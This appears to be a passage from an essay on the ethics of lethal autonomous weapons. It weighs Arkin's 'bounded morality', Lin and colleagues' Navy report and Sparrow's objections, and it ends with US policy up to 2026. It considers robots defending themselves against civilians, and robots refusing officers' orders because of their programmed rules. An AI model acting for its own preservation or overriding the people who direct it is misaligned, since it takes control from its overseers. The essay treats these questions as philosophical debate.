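The prototype falls far short of the principle, though it uses the principle's name. Its search stops at the first weapon that brings the expected harm under the limit. On the convoy mission it selected a bomb, which in the researchers' invented figures had a 90% chance of success and could harm civilians up to 2,000 feet away. The search ended before reaching the Hellfire missiles, which could harm civilians only within 20 feet. Each missile had just a 20% chance of success, but the aircraft carried four, and if the shots were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed was about 59% (1 − 0.8⁴). A commander who intended to spare the people in the taxi might have tried the missiles first. The designers could fix this easily, but somebody would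 have to decide how much military success to give up for a civilian life.

The second idea is that robots do not need to defend themselves. Lin and colleagues doubted that this was practical. They asked whether a military robot, which costs from $100,000 to several million dollars, should be able to protect itself from a civilian who threatens to destroy it. They also worried that an enemy who trapped a ground robot might get it intact, rather than as wreckage like a downed aircraft, and could reprogram it to attack its former owners.

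The argument from cost is weak as a justification for lethal force. A soldier may kill in self-defence because their own life is at stake, and a machine's price is not a comparable reason for killing a civilian. Capture is a more serious problem, because a stolen robot could kill people. But a robot could run away, use non-lethal force or disable itself, although Lin and colleagues warn that an enemy might learn to trigger a built-in off switch. They did not settle the matter, since they called for a compromise between restraint and protection but also listed robots without a self-defence mechanism in their conclusions as an option worth exploring. Arkin's position was not absolute either, since he wrote that self-preservation need not be a robot's "foremost drive, if at all".

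### Arkin's later limits and the moratorium

By 2015 Arkin held that lethal autonomous weapons should be used only in specialised missions where bounded morality applies, such as clearing rooms, countering snipers or guarding the perimeter of the Korean Demilitarized Zone. He would use them in high-intensity wars between states and not against insurgents, because they would be less likely to encounter civilians. He also wanted them to work alongside soldiers instead of replacing them, and wanted people to be able to override them while they are running.

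The ban on counterinsurgency is sensible, but it weakens Arkin's use of the 2006 survey. The troops surveyed were fighting insurgents in Iraq, so his main evidence that soldiers behave badly comes from the kind of war in which he would not use the robots. He also wanted robots to help where human beings "are often at their worst". If that is where civilians and fighters are hard to tell apart, robots are least fit for the situations in which they are most needed.

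Room clearing is a similarly strange item on the list, because the task is narrow but the room may contain a gunman, a family or both. The human override may also be of limited use in fast fighting, since Arkin argued for autonomy partly on the grounds that machines can process information faster than people before they fire.

Arkin supported a moratorium in both of the later articles. In the earlier one, he endorsed the call by Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, for a halt until the technology met international standards. In 2015 he backed a moratorium on developing and deploying the weapons until they could reduce civilian casualties, but urged that research continue. He opposed a permanent ban as premature because it would give up the chance to save civilian lives, though he would accept one if the weapons proved unable to do that.

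Arkin's proposed moratorium was more cautious than the policy Lin and colleagues had recommended in 2008. They wanted rigorous testing and a gradual introduction, but thought most of the dangers too distant to justify delaying research. Arkin did not want to delay research either, but his moratorium would keep the weapons out of use until someone had shown that they protected civilians better than soldiers do, which his own laboratory's simulations could not do.

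## Objections about the boundary and about responsibility

A boundary around a robot's mission helps only if the robot can handle what happens inside it, and critics have doubted since 2007 that robots can. They have also asked who is to blame when an attack goes wrong, and whether a machine should kill people even when the attack goes as planned.

### Judgment inside a narrow mission

Lin and colleagues imagine a robot entering a building where terrorists are hiding, just as a girl chases her ball towards the robot. Searching one building is a narrow task, but the robot still has to work out why someone is running at it. In another example, which they take from Noel Sharkey, a child points an ice cream cone at a robot patrolling a city. The child would be in danger even if the robot followed John Canning's proposal to shoot only at weapons, because the robot might mistake the cone for a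 weapon.

Sharkey, in *Killing Made Easy*, argued that machines could not tell civilians from fighters. A programmer can write "if civilian, do not shoot", but the laws of war contain no definition of a civilian that a computer could use. The 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense, and the 1977 protocol defines a civilian only as someone who is not a combatant. Sensors can detect a person but reveal little else. Since insurgents rarely wear uniforms, a robot would have to understand what people intend. Sharkey's examples are children forced to carry empty rifles and insurgents burying their dead.

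The point about definitions has become much less convincing. A program that learns from labelled examples needs no written definition, and automatic target recognition is now routine in Ukraine, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from a Washington think tank. The point about intentions remains more convincing. Arkin's simulated aircraft spared a funeral only because the mission data marked the cemetery as a landmark.

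Intentions are hard to read because any kind of knowledge can be relevant. Pfaff (2020), in *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Technologies*, describes soldiers who burst into a room looking for an insurgent and see several children running at them with knives. If the village is Sikh, the soldiers may know that the daggers are symbolic, and may see from the way the children run that they are playing. Nobody would think to list Sikh customs among the requirements for a house search. An early reader of the Navy report similarly complained on an online forum that some of the work it gave to special-purpose robots sounded as hard as building a general AI.

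Lin and colleagues reply that a frightened soldier might shoot the girl too, and that a robot, having no fear, may be less likely to. They suggest that a robot that does no worse than a soldier may be good enough until the technology improves. In *Robots and Respect*, a 2016 article that ends by supporting a ban, Robert Sparrow says this is arguably the wrong standard. He argues that negligently killing two civilians for every ten combatants is not excused by the fact that other soldiers kill three. Soldiers are free to obey the law, so it is reasonable to expect perfect compliance from them even though they seldom achieve it.

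This argument is convincing about crimes and negligence but much less convincing about honest mistakes. A soldier who shoots the girl after taking every reasonable care has done something terrible but has not committed a crime. Armies send out soldiers knowing that some will make such mistakes, so Sparrow needs a further reason why it would be wrong to send a robot that makes fewer. Comparing robots with soldiers seems right in principle, but it requires error rates, which Arkin's evidence lacked.

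Sparrow also accepts that the ethical case for autonomous targeting is stronger in restricted domains than critics have typically acknowledged, and that robots might prove more reliable than people there. His best examples of targets are submarines, aircraft, artillery and tanks, which have distinctive shapes and signals and often fight where there are few civilians. He thinks a carefully drawn kill box could also greatly reduce the risk, though he calls it more controversial to rely on civilians having left after a warning. He expects the problem to remain unsolved in cities for the foreseeable future.

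Even at sea, a robot would still need some judgment. A warship so badly damaged that its whole crew is busy keeping it afloat is no longer a legitimate target, but it may look the same on radar as one that can still fight. Sparrow's concession is still good evidence for bounded morality, provided that the boundary limits what the robot may attack as well as where. The concession gives much less support to a robot sentry that shoots people.

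Treating everyone inside a boundary as a target also reverses a legal presumption. Under the 1977 protocol, armies must treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, while a robot in a guarded zone treats anyone it finds as an enemy. This is defensible only if the boundary has removed the doubt, which requires that people nearby know about it. Lin and colleagues make such knowledge a condition of using sentry robots. Yet in their chapter on risk they hold that civilians have no right to know what danger they are in, and that explaining the danger to an enemy population could even look like terrorism. For a confined robot the first view has to be right, because civilians who haven't been warned may enter the zone without knowing it.

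### Rules without numbers

Even if the robot identifies everyone correctly, it still has to decide how many civilian deaths an attack may cause, and the laws of war give no figure. The US military's counterinsurgency manual, which Sharkey quotes, rules out harm that is "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage".

A single figure would probably be wrong anyway because, as Sparrow points out, the acceptable harm depends on what destroying the target would achieve, what other means are available, and whether the chance to attack will come again. If an enemy commander is in a crowded market today and will be alone on a desert road tomorrow, attacking today is much harder to justify than if he were about to disappear. To tell these cases apart, the robot would have to understand the wider campaign. Sparrow doubts that any computer could do this without human-level general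 intelligence.

Officers could set a figure for each mission, as in Arkin's table, but the better reply is to choose missions that don't require the robot to weigh anything. Sparrow accepts that in the air, in space or underwater, it might be possible to guarantee in advance that destroying any military object in the area would be justified.

On land, a commander could get some of the same benefit by setting the permitted civilian harm at zero. That rule is stricter than the law, and a programmer can write it down exactly. It would make the robot give up some lawful attacks, and an enemy could exploit it by keeping a civilian nearby. The rule also works only if the robot detects the civilian. These drawbacks seem acceptable for a weapon that cannot weigh a life against a military gain.

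Sparrow objects more deeply to the whole project of coding ethics. He argues that ethics depends on what actions mean, and that no set of rules for telling murder from other killing captures why murder is a great evil. He concludes that only a crude behaviourism could make sense of a machine that behaves ethically without being a full moral agent. But bounded morality requires only the behaviour. Allen, Wallach and Smit wanted machines that act *as if* they were moral agents, and a civilian whom the robot correctly leaves alone is just as safe whether or not the robot understands why murder is evil. Sparrow's point matters when the rules don't cover a situation, because a robot without that understanding then has nothing else to guide it.

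### Testing and changing conditions

Lin and colleagues worry about what they call the first-generation problem. Engineers usually find some of a new product's faults only after people start using it. They can correct a web browser after its release, but an armed robot's faults may kill people before engineers find them. In October 2007, a semi-autonomous cannon used by the South African army malfunctioned, killing nine soldiers on its own side and wounding 14. A switch that lets a distant operator disable the robot does not solve the problem, because the operator uses it only after something has gone wrong.

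Lin and colleagues answer that the robot should be tested in stages. It would start in an artificial setting with no people present, pass increasingly difficult tests, and meet civilians only at the end. They claim that this would reduce most of the main risks. But a few pages later they write that a battlefield may differ greatly from a test site, and that nobody can test complex software in every possible use, so testers cannot expect to find every flaw.

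The second passage is more realistic, and simple statistics make the problem worse. If a robot makes no errors in *n* independent trials, testers can be 95% confident only that its true error rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that it shoots the wrong person less than once in 1,000 encounters, they would need about 3,000 encounters without a mistake, all resembling those it will have in war. Testing at a site with no people also can't show whether a robot can tell children from fighters. An army could get around this by placing the robot unarmed beside human sentries and recording when it would have fired.

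Confinement helps most with testing, because testers can reproduce a fenced strip of ground far better than a war. However, the test results hold only while the robot stays on that kind of ground, and soldiers may find other uses for it. Sharkey describes the MARCbot, a small, cheap robot that looked like a toy truck and carried a camera for finding explosives under vehicles. One American unit loaded its MARCbots with antipersonnel mines, sent them down alleys after insurgents, and blew up any insurgents they found. Operators controlled these robots, so the machines' judgment was not the problem, but the soldiers abandoned the mission the designers had intended as soon as they had another use for the robots.

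Conditions can also change without anyone breaking a rule. Pfaff reports that some units in Iraq used a program to pick the safest convoy routes from records of past attacks. It once recommended one of the most dangerous roads in the area, because convoys had stopped using that road and so had not been attacked there recently. American soldiers died on that road. The program was working as designed, but the soldiers' caution had made its data misleading.

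Sparrow thinks a robot could not recognise that it has left its boundary and call for help, because a machine that cannot judge ethical questions reliably cannot judge when its answers are unreliable. He is right about subtle changes, such as an enemy unit that has stopped fighting, which the robot may not notice. But a robot can check its position and the time without any ethical understanding, so it can tell when it has crossed a limit of place or time.

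American policy already includes limits of the simpler kind. The US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Such a weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or get more input from an operator. Senior officials must review a system again if its missions, surroundings or targets change substantially. This is close to what Lin and colleagues wanted, and it deals with the gradual spread of their robots into new work better than their own report did. But it would not have stopped the unit with the MARCbots, because that unit did not ask for a review.

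An official told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive regulates autonomous weapons but does not prohibit any particular one. Delegates to the UN talks have discussed similar limits on targets, area and duration, but the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums still have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon.

The American limits may soon change. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. In late July, with the update still pending, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* warned that people routinely confuse the existing categories of weapon, which can lead to dangerous oversights in deployment. CSIS wants the definition to cover the software that assigns targets to drones as well as the drones. Such software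 would be a hard case for bounded morality because an officer can restrict where a gun operates, but software that directs hundreds of drones along a front encounters nearly every situation that arises there.

The Pentagon has also disputed how far a supplier may limit the use of its product. In January 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy under which AI suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models. The AI company Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon took coercive action against it. "Lawful" is a wider boundary than the one Lin and colleagues had in mind, because a use can be legal even if the system was never designed or tested for it.

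### Who answers for the robot

In a 2007 paper that Lin and colleagues discuss at length, Sparrow argued that armies should not use autonomous weapons because it is immoral to fight with a weapon that can commit a war crime for which no one can fairly be held responsible. He reasoned that the programmer would not have chosen the attack and the commander would not have controlled it. The robot would have chosen it, in a sense, but nobody can meaningfully punish a robot.

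Lin and colleagues answer with what they call slave morality. A military robot may choose its means, but other people set its final goals, so it lacks the autonomy that Kant thought necessary for blame. It is therefore a tool, and people are responsible for the tools they choose. The commander who deploys the robot is responsible for what it does, unless someone deliberately misprogrammed it or the manufacturer built it badly and the commander didn't know. A soldier cannot escape blame by citing orders, because he could have disobeyed them, whereas the robot "literally could not disobey orders intentionally".

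This is a fairly good argument that the robot is not to blame, but a weaker one that the commander is. Sparrow's problem was one of control, and a tool can be hard to control even if it has no goals of its own. For example, a robot that uses machine learning may learn a bad way to recognise fighters and kill farmers, even with the laws of war fixed in its program. The error is neither deliberate misprogramming nor, in any ordinary sense, faulty manufacture, so their rule holds the commander responsible for something he could not have foreseen. Pfaff describes the same gap, in which the developer, the manufacturer and the operator can all do their jobs properly and the machine can still do unjustified harm.

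Some of this harm may be accidental, and accidents are not always someone's fault. Lin and colleagues also point out that civil courts can divide liability, for example by assigning 10% to one party and 90% to another. That would help to compensate victims, but a war crime calls for punishment, which requires someone who is guilty. Pfaff worries that if enough violations go unpunished, people will stop taking the rules seriously, and officers will learn to blame the machine for their own misconduct. He wants to spread responsibility among the people who buy, design, build and use such systems. Where an operator cannot intervene, Pfaff would allow a system only if commanders can trust it to do at least as well as soldiers in that situation.

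That last condition is a boundary, and it gives Lin and colleagues a better answer to Sparrow than slave morality does. If testers have established the conditions in which a robot works, a commander who sends it into others is at fault for doing so, even if he could not have predicted whom it would shoot. If it fails in conditions they approved, investigators can look first at the designers and testers. Some failures will still be nobody's fault, but there should be fewer of them, and they will resemble accidents with well-maintained aircraft more than crimes for which nobody can be blamed.

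The current American rule also puts the burden on people. Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, reports that those who authorise, direct or operate these weapons must take appropriate care and follow the laws of war. This standard is sensible, but it doesn't make a careful commander guilty of an error no one could have predicted. Sparrow acknowledged in 2016 that his argument about responsibility was controversial. He thought that at least some of the weapons then in early development had no agency and arguably just carried out their commanders' intentions.

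Slave morality also seems to conflict with another claim in the Navy report. Lin and colleagues count it as an advantage that a robot programmed with the laws of war would refuse immoral orders, "unlike human soldiers who are trained to unfailingly follow all orders". Twelve pages later, they say that a robot cannot intentionally disobey, whereas a soldier can. The remark about soldiers is wrong, since soldiers are legally expected to refuse plainly criminal orders. The two claims about the robot can both be true if it refuses an order because it is obeying an earlier instruction. When it refuses to attack the house full of children, it is obeying the people who wrote its rules instead of the officer in front of it.

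If the robot can refuse an order, the officer cannot be the only person responsible for what it does. Suppose the robot refuses to attack a house because of a sensor reading that turns out to be wrong, and the insurgents inside kill a passing patrol. The officer ordered the attack that would have prevented this. A car that locks out drunk drivers is still a tool, but if the lock wrongly strands someone in an emergency, the driver is not to blame. Likewise, responsibility for a mistaken refusal belongs to whoever designed and approved the robot's veto. Lin and colleagues ask who would be responsible in such a case but leave the question open.

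### Respect for the people it kills

Sparrow thinks a military robot may wrong the people it kills even if it stays within its boundary, shoots only enemy soldiers, and has a commander who accepts responsibility. He starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's view that soldiers must treat even their enemies as persons, so an attack must be a response to the person attacked and not merely to a situation. If a machine picks the target, it can seem that nobody has decided whether this particular person should die.

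Sparrow acknowledges that an officer who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates probably doesn't know who is there either, and that people who lay mines cannot know who will step on them. If those weapons leave room for the required relationship between the killer and the killed, a robot might too, with the officer who launched it counting as the killer. He therefore adds a second argument, that respect depends partly on convention. Mutilating an enemy's corpse is a war crime although the dead feel nothing, because people widely understand it as an expression of contempt. Many people feel the same revulsion at killer robots as at mutilation, and a public opinion survey found high levels of hostility to them. Sparrow argues that using them therefore expresses disrespect.

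The comparison with corpses is clever but not quite fair, because mutilating the dead protects nobody, while a robot that made fewer mistakes than soldiers would save civilian lives. It would be odd to let those civilians die to avoid insulting enemy soldiers. The hostility in the survey may also come partly from a belief that robots will kill the wrong people, in which case it could fade if they proved reliable. Sparrow accepts that conventions change and admits that the theoretical case for treating these weapons as evil in themselves is weaker than critics have sometimes claimed. He still thinks it is strong enough to justify prohibition.

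Lin and colleagues hardly considered the matter in 2008. They asked whether robots that make ethical decisions might affront human dignity, and replied that such worries seemed to rest on the slippery slope fallacy. That reply answers someone who predicts a later catastrophe, but not Sparrow, who locates the wrong in the killing itself. A boundary does not answer him merely by making the robot more accurate. His objection barely applies to the Phalanx when it shoots down a missile, since no person is the target, but it applies fully to the Korean sentry gun, even if everyone the gun shoots is an enemy soldier.
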